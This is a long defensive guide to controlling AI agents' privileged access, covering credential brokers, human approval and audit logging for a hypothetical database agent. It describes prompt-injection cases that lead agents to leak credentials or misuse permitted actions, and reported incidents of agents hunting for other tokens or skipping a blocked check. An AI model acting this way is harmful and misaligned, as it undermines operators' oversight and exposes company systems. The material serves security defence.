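An action can satisfy every limit and still be a mistake. Suppose the index agent starts a blocking rebuild at noon on the busiest table in the orders database. It uses the right database, operation and index, and finishes within 15 minutes, but customers can't place orders until it's done. In HashiCorp's example, an instruction hidden in a pull request could make an agent that is authorised to post comments post one calling dangerous code safe. Similarly, He and Yu concede that their broker would carry out a harmful action if the approval system had certified it.

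Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. If the index agent opened 40 tasks at once and rebuilt a large index in every database, each credential would be correct, but the company's whole business might slow drastically. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The service that checks the task list can easily prevent this particular case by refusing to open more than two rebuilds at a time, but a rule for combinations that nobody has thought of is much harder to write.

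The target system might catch more mistakes if it could compare each request with the purpose of the task, but there is no shared vocabulary for purposes. The only type of RAR entry that Vault accepts contains a path, the permitted operations and limits on arguments, with no field for a purpose such as "find out why orders are slow". The database receives only an account name and a command. Somebody therefore has to translate the task into permissions beforehand, and RAR doesn't specify how.

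Two proposals would fill part of this gap. Under *Mission Bound OAuth Profile*, an application would submit the task in ordinary language, and the authorisation server would translate it into permissions. The user would approve both the task and the permissions. The credentials would also carry a reference to the task, so that systems run by different organisations could link requests made for the same task. This would help most where a task crosses several systems, but a user who doesn't understand the permissions could approve ones that don't match the task.

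*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would let tokens carry proposed rules written in Rego, a language for access policies. Target systems that support Rego could then apply more detailed conditions than a list of paths allows. But sharing a rule language does not give companies a shared set of terms for purposes, so two companies could still describe the same task in incompatible ways. The proposal was a first draft in March 2026 and was set to expire in September.

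For now, only the company's own task list records why the index agent has its permissions. The database will run any rebuild the account permits, whether the agent is repairing a slow index or following an instruction it found in a customer's address field.

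## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

The limits on the index agent's credential apply to anyone who has it, including a thief. If the model can read the password, a planted instruction can make the agent send it to an attacker, who can then log in without the agent. The company can prevent this by letting the agent use the credential without receiving it.

### Where a secret can end up

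Suppose the agent asks for access to the orders database, and the password arrives as the result of a tool call. Copies can then build up in six places:

1. The model's context. The model can repeat the password in any later output.
2. The model provider's servers. Unless the company runs the model itself, the agent's program sends the context to the provider, usually again at every step. According to Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, a vault vendor's product announcement, most organisations don't want this even when no attacker is involved.
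3. Files. The agent may write the password into a script or a command to log in, and the script and the command history can outlast the task.
4. Tool output. A failed login can produce an error message with the connection details in it, and the message goes back to the model.
5. Logs. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026), a July security notice from Amazon's cloud business, disclosed that some versions of its toolkit for building agents had written every prompt and full response into customers' logs without masking anything.
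6. Memory. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and a note that includes the password puts it back into the context next week.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these systems were built to store and retrieve text, not to protect secrets. If someone pastes a permanent API key into a chat, anyone who finds it in one of these systems can use it until it is revoked.

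Tool output can expose credentials to the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) from a public marketplace. About 3% had credential leaks or related security problems, and debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the problems. For example, a programmer might add a line that prints a key to check that it has loaded. In an ordinary program, the key appears on the programmer's screen, but agent software commonly feeds printed output to the model.

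### Why an instruction is weak protection

Telling the model never to reveal a password doesn't stop a tool from printing it or a log from recording it. It also doesn't help if the agent mistakes an attacker's website for the real one.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them invented account details and having them handle login requests and emails, some genuine and some fraudulent. It counted a leak only when the agent submitted details to an unauthorised site. Every model leaked, even when the user had only asked it to sort an inbox. When the user urged caution, some agents left almost all the genuine tasks unfinished.

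The agents did better when they were given a list of official addresses and told to check it. For most models, this reduced both leaks and wrongful refusals when the user had asked for a login. The test didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better still. But ordinary code reliably compares an address with a list, so there is little reason to leave that to a model.

### The agent receives the secret

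In the simplest arrangement, the agent's program gets a password from the vault and uses it to log in to the database. A careful programmer keeps the password out of the model's context by storing it in an environment variable. This prevents many accidental leaks, but an agent that can run commands can usually read the variable.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early design for the company's hosted agents ran code written by the model in the same container (a walled-off environment for running programs) that held the credentials. An attacker who planted an instruction only had to get the model to look around the container to find the credentials. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions but didn't want to rely on that alone, because it would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token. It moved the tokens for outside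 tools to a vault that model-written code can't reach.

When Anthropic creates the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, it puts each code repository's token in the local copy's connection settings. The agent can then use Git, which tracks versions of code, to fetch and send code without handling the token. Git often keeps these settings in a readable file beside the code, so a company that copies this design should check that its agent can't open the file.

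### A separate tool process holds it

Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, puts the secret in a different container from the agent. As Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe the design, it would work like this for the index agent:

1. The platform starts one container for the agent and another for the database tool. The tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
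2. It gives the database password only to the tool's container.
3. The agent asks the tool to rebuild an index, over a local network connection that the containers share.
4. The tool logs in, rebuilds the index and returns the result.

The containers have separate files and processes, so the agent can't read the tool's environment. Agyn also gives each agent its own network identity when it starts and blocks any service its rules don't permit.

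Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials. That is true only if the tool never returns the password, and Zhang's study found many tools that print their passwords. The containers also share a kernel, so an attacker who finds a kernel flaw may be able to move from one container to the other. The paper compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but reports no attacks against Agyn.

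### A broker uses it

A broker on another machine avoids the shared kernel. For web services, it can add the credential to a request on the way out. Agent Vault, an open-source broker from Infisical, does this by swapping a placeholder for the real token, as Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes:

1. The agent prepares a request to GitHub with a placeholder such as `__github_token__` where the token should be.
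2. The agent's machine sends the request to the broker instead of to GitHub.
3. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule for GitHub's address and decrypts the real token.
4. It replaces the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. GitHub's response comes back through the broker.

Infisical writes that the broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the request. If that includes the body, a misled agent could write the placeholder in a public comment, and the broker would replace it with the real token, making the token public. A company should test whether this happens and restrict the replacement to the part of the request that carries the login.

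For a database, the broker opens the session and performs the operation itself, much as He and Yu's broker does. The index agent sends only its identity document and the name of an index. The broker checks both against the open task, uses a credential from the vault to rebuild the index, and reports to the agent whether the rebuild worked.

| Who has the secret | What an attacker gains by misleading the model | What an attacker gains by controlling the agent's machine |
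|---|---|---|
| The agent | The secret, which works wherever the target system accepts it until it expires | The same, for every secret the agent has |
| A separate tool process on the same machine | Use of the tool, and the secret only if the tool reveals it | Probably the secret, because the tool's process is on that machine |
| A broker on another machine | Any request the broker permits | The same requests, sent directly and much faster |

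An agent that uses a broker still holds one secret, its login to the broker. Agent Vault stores this login in a setting that the agent can read. If the broker is reachable from the internet, a thief with the login could use every service the agent can use, so Infisical advises keeping the broker on a private network. A login to an internet-facing broker is an exception to the promise in agentgateway (2026), which describes another broker, that nothing on the agent's side of the connection is worth stealing.

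In September, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers found no credential in its environment, in the request it had prepared or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive. The credential was not in the replies, so the broker had not attached it to requests for the wrong destination. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or an attacker who controls a permitted website, but another company could repeat most of it in an afternoon.

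### What Ping's product covers

Ping Identity sells a broker called Agent Privilege for assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor that run on an employee's computer. According to Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* (2026), the broker sits between the agent and MCP servers, inserts the credentials, and can limit access by time and by tool. For Git, it uses short-lived certificates and records which person an agent was working for when the agent changed the code.

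A separate Ping product for human administrators covers servers and databases. Agent Privilege could reach the 40 databases only if the company put an MCP server in front of them. A vendor's agent product may cover far fewer target systems than its PAM does, so a company should ask which ones it covers. Agent Privilege also treats the agent as an extension of its user, so the agent has no identity of its own. That suits a coding assistant, but the index agent often starts work at night, when it isn't acting for anyone.

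### Setting up the broker

A broker is effective only if the agent can't bypass it. Programs usually find the broker through a setting called `HTTPS_PROXY`, which the agent can remove, as Infisical's *Agent Vault* acknowledges. Some programs ignore the setting. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of the standard function for web requests in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. A company using a broker therefore needs firewall rules that block every route from the agent's machine except the one to the broker. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent's container has no network connection, only a local channel to the broker.

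The databases should also accept the agent's accounts only from the broker's address. A password that leaks anyway is then useless from anywhere else.

Next, the company lists the destinations the broker will forward to. The agent can still send data to any of them, so sites where anyone can open an account are a risk. A misled agent could log in to a permitted file-sharing site with the attacker's key and upload customer records to the attacker's account. Agent Vault would prevent this because it removes any credentials the agent attached and then adds the right one.

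Responses can contain secrets too. Some services return a new key when asked to create one, and others repeat the caller's key in an error message. hoop.dev, which sells such a gateway, describes masking keys that a service returns. Masking depends on recognising the secret, and Kenney and colleagues concede that pattern matching can miss unfamiliar formats. It is safer to block requests meant to create or display a credential, and to mask any secrets in the remaining responses.

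The company also has to remove the secrets already on the agent's machine. Anthropic warns that even a folder the agent can only read may contain passwords in `.env` files, cloud keys, Git credentials or private keys. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a leftover file of this kind, which a broker would not have removed.

### Web services, databases and SSH

To add a token to an encrypted web request, the broker has to decrypt it, so the agent's machine must trust a certificate that the broker controls. Alternatively, a tool outside the sandbox can make the request itself. This avoids the decryption, but somebody has to write a tool for each service. The extra work is often worthwhile for privileged access, because a tool that offers three actions is easier to check than a connection that accepts any request.

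A direct connection to PostgreSQL is an exception to Infisical's claim that every request an agent makes eventually becomes encrypted web traffic. PostgreSQL has its own protocol, so a web broker can't log in to it. For the index agent, the company needs either a broker that supports this protocol or a tool that runs outside the agent's machine. hoop.dev describes registering both databases and internal web services with its gateway, which then logs in with its own credentials. A small tool with two actions, reading statistics and rebuilding a named index, would also be enough.

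With SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote server, the broker can open the session and pass commands through, which lets it check each one. It can instead sign a short-lived certificate for a key that the agent's program holds. This second method is simpler, but it gives the agent a working credential that anyone who controls the agent's machine can use until it expires.

### Credentials attached to the sandbox

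A company can set all this up and still leave a credential within reach, because cloud platforms often give credentials to the machines they run. In September, the PAM vendor BeyondTrust published research on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. The researchers found two flaws in Amazon's toolkit that could let untrusted input run commands inside an agent's sandbox. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these commands could then obtain the temporary credentials of the role attached to that sandbox.

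The isolation around the sandbox held, but the credentials were exposed because they were inside the sandbox. This affected only customers who had attached a role, used a vulnerable version and let untrusted input reach the affected function. Anyone who stole the credentials could do whatever the role permitted, and the activity might look legitimate in Amazon's logs.

Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that Amazon's first fix, in April, didn't fully work and that a second followed in July. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), AWS advised customers to install version 1.18.1 or later or, if they couldn't, to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the function.

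Updating fixes these two flaws, but the next flaw would expose the same credentials. The more lasting defence, which BeyondTrust also recommends, is to attach no role when the code doesn't need cloud access. If the code does need it, the role should permit very little, and the company should monitor what the sandbox does.

A second case shows why the role matters. On 8 October, the security firm Zenity reported that anyone able to chat with one public AgentCore agent could get its cloud credentials with a single message. According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), these credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations and stored API keys. Amazon doesn't consider this a vulnerability, but Zenity says the company had made the credentials harder to get in February and cut back the overly broad default role by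 the end of September. Customers who set up their agents earlier should check which role they have.

### What a broker costs

A broker adds a network hop to every request. In Kubernetes, He and Yu measured a median delay of about 28 milliseconds. At that rate, a coding agent that makes 500 requests in a row would wait about 14 seconds longer. Infisical recommends placing the broker close to the agent, on the same private network but on a separate machine.

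Compatibility causes more trouble. In one test by Kenney and colleagues, the key stayed safe, but the service refused the request because the broker put the key in the header instead of the web address, where the service expected it. Every service with its own way of logging in needs setup and testing, though placeholders reduce the work.

A broker also concentrates trust, because it can use every credential in its care. If it decrypts web traffic, it can also read everything the agent sends. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, cites a March attack on LiteLLM, a program that holds many companies' keys because they use it to route requests to AI providers. Attackers put credential-stealing code into published versions of the program. Hartman's proposed design separates the service that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so an attacker who takes over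 the approval service still has no passwords. Infisical now separates its newer broker from the store that holds the secrets.

Because of these drawbacks, Hartman's draft internet standard, which expired in September, recommends giving the agent a short-lived token tied to a key, and using a broker only when the target system can't support this. Infisical objects that an attacker can still steal a short-lived credential. Hartman's approach makes sense for an agent that makes thousands of calls to a cloud service with narrow tokens. The index agent makes few requests, and the company already needs a program that checks which index the agent is trying to rebuild, so a broker adds little overhead.

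### Misuse through the broker

Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from one to five, before and after adding a broker, and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. The scores are their own judgment. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell less, from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15.

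A broker keeps a thief from using the credential elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a misled agent from misusing the credential through the broker. If a coding agent is allowed to publish to GitHub, a planted instruction can make it publish the company's private code. Because the request is permitted, the broker will attach the correct token, even though the agent never sees it.

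## Requiring human approval for high-impact access

Just-in-time access does little by itself against a misled agent, because the agent can request it. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests giving agents no permanent roles and letting them "self-elevate" when a task needs one, but an agent following a planted instruction can also self-elevate. The decision about each request therefore has to depend on something the agent can't bring about itself.

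### Conditions for issuing access

An open work ticket is the simplest condition. For the index agent, the monitoring system or an administrator opens a ticket when a database slows down. Requiring one cuts the agent's eligible privilege from nearly 28,800 database-hours a month to about 30.

A maintenance window is a period in which the company permits a kind of work, such as 01:00 to 05:00 for index rebuilds. A window alone is a weak control because requests would succeed for 4,800 database-hours a month (40 databases × 4 hours × 30 nights), and a misled agent could wait until night. When access also requires an open task, the window prevents badly timed work, such as a blocking rebuild on the busiest table at noon.

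A policy check compares the exact action with written rules. The broker can verify that the command is a rebuild, that the index belongs to the database in the task, and that no more than one other rebuild is running. Because ordinary code runs these checks, their accuracy doesn't decline over many requests, but they catch only the problems that somebody foresaw.

Coding tools often leave this check to a second AI model. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's checking model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The index agent performs only two kinds of action, so its rules can be written in code.

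One approver can catch what the rules don't cover, such as a big sale starting at noon. Requiring two approvals also protects against an administrator who is dishonest or whose account an attacker has taken over. The approvals have to come from different people, which takes some care to set up. In OpenBao, an open-source vault derived from HashiCorp's, a sample policy requires two approvals from managers or team leads and one from a "superuser". OpenBao's *Control groups* explains that a person in both groups can satisfy both requirements with one approval, so two people may be enough instead of three.

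### Who may create the condition

Google Cloud suggests letting a service account or another agent approve requests automatically after checking the ticket. This works if only people and the monitoring system can open tickets. If the index agent can also open them, it can create a ticket, request access and get approval within seconds. If the system turns customers' emails into tickets, an outside attacker could create the required ticket by sending an email.

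The index agent should therefore be able to read its tasks and add notes, but not open, reopen or widen a task. Its sub-agents need the same restriction. By default, OpenBao stops requesters from approving their own requests, but it might treat a sub-agent with its own identity as a different user. The approvers' group should therefore contain only people.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. A second agent may catch an honest mistake, but text planted to mislead the first agent may also mislead the second if it reads it. A second agent's approval is therefore better as an extra check than as the only requirement.

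An administrator who asked the agent for help can judge well whether its access request matches what she wanted. Her approval helps protect against a misled agent, but it does not protect the company if she is dishonest. To protect the company from insiders, the product has to prevent both the agent and the person it acts for from approving the request.

The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that decided for itself would see no reason to ask if it had mistaken a dangerous action for routine maintenance. The company should put the rules in the PAM product, where the agent can't change them, rather than tell the agent to ask before doing anything risky.

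For the database company, the rules could look like this:

| Access level | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read technical data | Read statistics in one database | Open task |
| Make a minor change that the company can undo | Rebuild one index between 01:00 and 05:00 | Open task, maintenance window and policy check |
| Make a change that may interrupt business, or a minor one that the company can't undo | Rebuild one index during the day | Open task, policy check and one approver |
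| Make a serious change with a tested recovery | Change a setting that affects a whole database | Open task, policy check and two approvers |
| Administer accounts, or destroy something with no sure recovery | Create an administrator, drop a table, delete backups or logs | No access for the agent, which may propose the action to a person |

The index agent's own credentials allow nothing beyond daytime rebuilds. Other agents may need two-approver access, and the company should count how often they use it. If an agent needs two-approver access every day, its task probably needs a narrower tool.

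### What the approver should see

Suppose the orders database slows down shortly before noon and the agent wants to rebuild an index without waiting for the night. The approver, a database administrator, gets the request on her phone:

| Part of the request | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Rebuild the index "orders_by_customer" without blocking the table | Perform maintenance |
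| Target | The production orders database | Database server |
| Reason | Monitoring opened a task at 11:40 because order searches had slowed down | Performance |
| Requester | index-agent, acting on its own authority, with the owner's name | Service account |
| Duration | One rebuild, at most 15 minutes | Until further notice |
| How to undo it | Cancel the rebuild and remove the unfinished copy; the old index stays in use meanwhile | (nothing) |

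The request should describe the effect of the action as well as the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to the damage in 31 of them. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

The approver may also need to know about earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step gives the approver no reason to refuse. The researchers would include in the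 prompt the user's original restriction, a statement that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and links to the evidence.

The text shown to the approver should come from the system that will execute the action. If the agent writes it, a misled agent can describe a dangerous command as routine, and people are poor at noticing such deception. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents in realistic simulations, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with its checking model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

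The broker can fill in a fixed sentence for each of the index agent's two actions and take the reason from the task list. If the agent adds anything, the broker should label it as the agent's own account and show it last in the request.

### Tying approval to one action

An honest description is no help if the agent can get approval for one action and then perform another. OpenBao prevents this by keeping the request itself:

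1. The agent's program sends a request that requires approval. OpenBao stores a copy and doesn't carry it out yet.
2. OpenBao returns a single-use token with an expiry time, and a reference that lets an approver find the request.
3. The approver looks up the stored request, which includes the requester, the path and the contents, and approves it.
4. The program presents the token, and OpenBao carries out its stored copy.

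The agent can't substitute a different request or use the approval twice. OpenBao doesn't notify approvers, so the requester has to pass the reference on to them. The company should have a separate service do this, because otherwise the agent could send the reference with its own persuasive message.

If the request stored in a vault is for a database credential, the approval covers the creation of a temporary account but not the commands the agent runs with it. A broker that performs the rebuild itself can tie the approval to the command, as He and Yu's broker does with signed certificates. Ganesan's design goes further by having the approver's own device sign a fingerprint of the exact action.

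Approvals should also expire quickly. One OpenBao sample policy accepts them for five days, but the orders database may have a different problem by then. A sample rule in HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization* counts only approvals from the last hour, which is a better limit for index maintenance.

### How often to ask

A task consists of about 20 database statements, most of which read statistics. The company could ask a person to approve every statement or every task:

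6 tasks × 20 statements = 120 prompts a day

6 tasks × 1 approval = 6 prompts a day

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request with the most helpful display. At that rate, approving every statement would take about 66 minutes a day, while approving every task would take a little over three minutes. Even if the administrator spent two minutes on each of the six task requests, they would take only 12 minutes a day.

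Six is also the maximum under the company's rules, because rebuilds during the maintenance window don't need an approver. Ping Identity puts agents' requests through the same approval process as people's. This is convenient, but approvers who can handle a few human requests a day could easily get more than they can review when agents use the process.

When each task gets one approval, the approver decides whether the rebuild should happen now, but nobody reads the individual statements. The broker therefore has to check each statement and refuse any that falls outside the approved task.

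Figures from Anthropic suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a single step. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those rejections presumably happen because a developer prefers another design, not because the plan is unsafe. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands.

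### How well people catch bad requests

To find out whether people were checking permission prompts, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the firm was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the company required approval for every statement, its administrator would go past 50 prompts during the agent's third task of the day.

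Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was promoting the check as a replacement for approval prompts, and the testers had little to lose in an artificial environment. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

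A better display helps considerably. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
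| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it may be due to chance, because the study was small. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests, and they had more reason to be suspicious than an approver who sees one bad request a year.

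In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven out-of-scope actions. Excluding a harmless phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, they approved about 32%, including requests to read private messages and buy a lounge pass.

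Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups. Similarly, a company that writes "requires approval" beside every difficult case in its table is only postponing those decisions.

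Professionals admit to some of the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Because these answers are self-reported, their actual habits are probably worse.

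None of these studies tested administrators approving access through a PAM product. Those administrators may do better, because a developer approves her own agent's steps while trying to finish something, whereas a PAM approver is often a colleague with fewer requests to judge and no deadline that depends on them. But the colleague also knows less about the task, and bad requests are rarer, so the studies' percentages can't predict a PAM approver's error rate. They do support keeping requests few and informative. The company can measure its own error rate by occasionally sending a harmless test request that the approver should refuse.

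The figures also show that a second approver helps more when each approver rejects most bad requests. If two people independently approved 24.2% of bad requests, about 6% would get past both. If each approved 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% would get past both. Real approvers are not independent, because a convincing request may fool both, and the second may check less carefully after seeing the first approval.

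### Refusal and silence

An administrator who refuses a request should also specify what the agent's program does next. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the administrator refuses a noon rebuild because of the sale, the agent may try again at night, but it should not drop the index and create a new one instead. She could therefore choose between "wait for the maintenance window", which puts the task back in the queue, and "stop", which closes the task so that the PAM product refuses all further requests for it.

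According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, a request in Google's product ends when any approver refuses it. An agent might still send a new request and reach a more lenient approver. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* gives a limit of ten open requests per user for each entitlement, but such a cap wouldn't prevent this, because a refused request is no longer open. The company should link each refusal to the task and show it to every later approver.

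The number of refusals by the policy check also needs a limit. Anthropic's tool stops an agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, then hands over to a person, or ends the program if nobody is there. Even three refusals in one task would be strange for the index agent, because it has only two actions to choose from.

If nobody answers, the request should expire without granting access. In Google's product, this happens after 24 hours, or at the planned start time for scheduled access, according to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*. The database company could wait an hour and then return the task to the queue for the night. For work that needs human approval and should run during a quiet period, Google lets requesters schedule access up to seven days ahead, so an administrator can approve in the afternoon what the agent will do at 02:00.

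### Emergency access

Sometimes a person has to act before anyone can approve. Google's product allows chosen responders to get access without waiting, provided they give a reason if the organisation requires one. At the database company, it could work like this:

1. The administrator on call logs in with her second factor, gives a reason and gets an hour's access to the affected database.
2. The PAM product immediately alerts a second person and records the session.
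3. It suspends the index agent's access to that database, so that the agent doesn't start a rebuild in the middle of the repair.
4. The next working day, someone else reviews what she did and whether the emergency was real.

An agent should never hold emergency credentials. They work without the usual conditions, and whoever uses them decides whether there is an emergency. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that falsely claims there is one. An agent might also use the credentials without any attacker involved, because it may treat a refusal as an obstacle to its task. In an incident recorded by Anthropic, an agent whose login failed began searching settings and files for other tokens. In another, a check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

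The administrator may be tempted to paste the emergency password into a conversation with the agent because the agent types faster than she does. The databases should therefore refuse emergency logins from the agent's machine and the broker. During the repair, the agent could analyse statistics she gives it and suggest commands for her to read and run herself.

Some agents do urgent work, such as containing an intruder at night. The company can approve a narrow, reversible response in advance, such as cutting one server off from the network for 30 minutes and alerting the person on call. Anything more drastic needs that person's approval.

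## Recording what agents do and revoking their access

The index agent can rebuild the wrong index because of something it read, even when every approval is in order. The company then has to find out what happened and revoke the agent's access before it repeats the mistake.

### What an audit record needs

Suppose the rebuild that the agent began at 02:00 was in the orders database, and the monitoring system had opened task 4127 for it. A complete record would have nine parts:

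| Part | Example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None, because monitoring opened the task | Task list or on-behalf-of token |
| Agent | index-agent, with the number of this run and the name of any sub-agent | Broker and Vault |
| Task | 4127 | Task list |
| Permission requested | A credential for index maintenance in the orders database | Vault |
| Permission granted, and by which rule | The same credential, under the agent's own policy | Vault |
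| Credential identifier | The lease ID and the temporary user name | Vault |
| Target system | The orders database | Broker and database |
| Action | Rebuild the index "orders_by_customer" | Broker and database |
| Result | Finished at 02:18 | Database |

The record should state "none" when nobody requested the work, because a blank could also mean that a name is missing.

### Vault's audit entry, field by field

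HashiCorp's tutorial about Danielle's code-review agent includes the entry that Vault wrote when the agent read the repository token. The tutorial prints these fields:

- `granting_policies` lists the rules that allowed the request. The two named ones are `danielle-developer`, which contains Danielle's permissions, and `agent-repo-reviewer-ceiling`, the agent's ceiling policy.
- `actor_entity_name` and `actor_entity_id` identify the agent, pr-reviewer-agent.
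- `enterprise_token_authorization_details` gives the session's limits, which here permit only reading the repository token.
- `enterprise_token_issuer` and `enterprise_token_audience` show that Auth0 issued the session's token for use with Vault.
- `enterprise_token_metadata` contains "t1781792504". The tutorial doesn't explain this value, which looks like a time in June 2026.

These fields identify the agent and the rules well, but not the person. HashiCorp promises that the audit metadata includes both identities, yet the metadata in this sample names only the agent. Danielle can be identified only by the name of her policy, which wouldn't be enough if her whole team shared the same policy. The full entry also has an `entity_id` field, and a company should check that it contains the person's ID in on-behalf-of requests.

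The two "actor" fields appear only in on-behalf-of requests, so an investigator who searched only those fields for the index agent would miss everything it did at night on its own authority.

The tutorial's search also leaves out refused requests and prints only part of each entry. HashiCorp's *Audit log entry schema* lists the remaining fields. Vault writes one entry for a request and another for the response, with the same request ID in both. Together they give the time, the path, the operation, the sender's network address, any error and whether the policies allowed the request. If Vault issued a credential with a lease, the response entry also includes the lease ID.

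Two of these fields can mislead an investigator. The network address may belong to a proxy, and it will always be the broker's if the index agent's requests reach Vault through the broker. The entry gives the token's TTL at the time of issue, and Vault doesn't update this value if someone later changes the token's lifetime, so adding it to the issue time may give the wrong expiry time.

### What the vault can't record

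Vault's log shows that the code-review agent received a GitHub token, but not whether the agent then posted a comment, changed another repository or did nothing. The agent's requests go to GitHub, so only GitHub, or a broker in front of it, can record them.

In this case the two logs are hard to match. Vault only stores the GitHub token, so the response has no lease ID, and every session uses the same token. If two sessions overlapped, GitHub's log might not show which posted a particular comment. A dynamic credential avoids the problem because its user name belongs to a single request.

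PostgreSQL doesn't log every statement by default, so an administrator has to turn on full logging. The agent's account can't turn it off, because ordinary accounts can't change the setting.

### Joining the logs

The company can join its logs using two shared identifiers. The task number links the task list, the broker and Vault, and the temporary user name links Vault and the database.

1. The broker puts the task number and the agent's name in a header of its request to Vault. Without the name, Vault would record only the broker. Vault logs only the headers that an administrator has selected, so she has to add this one.
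2. Vault creates the user name and returns it with the password. By default, it logs such values only as keyed hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can turn back into the originals. HashiCorp's *How to log data in audit devices without it being HMAC'd* explains how to exempt chosen fields. The administrator should exempt the user name, but never the password.
3. All the systems set their clocks from the same source, so that the entries line up.

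If the user name is still hashed in Vault's log, an investigator can take the name from the database's log, have Vault hash it and search Vault's log for that hash. Elastic's *Hashicorp Vault*, the documentation for a tool that collects Vault's logs, confirms that hashes can be compared with known values and specifies that the hashing applies to strings. A secret stored as a number might therefore appear in the log unhashed.

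For task 4127, the joined record could look like this:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:55 | Task list | Monitoring opened task 4127 because the orders database had slowed down |
| 02:00 | Broker | index-agent asked to rebuild "orders_by_customer" for task 4127 |
| 02:00 | Vault | Issued lease 9c4e for task 4127, with user name idx-7f2a |
| 02:01 | Database | idx-7f2a began to rebuild "orders_by_customer" |
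| 02:13 | Vault | Renewed lease 9c4e |
| 02:18 | Database | idx-7f2a finished the rebuild |
| 02:18 | Vault | Cancelled lease 9c4e |

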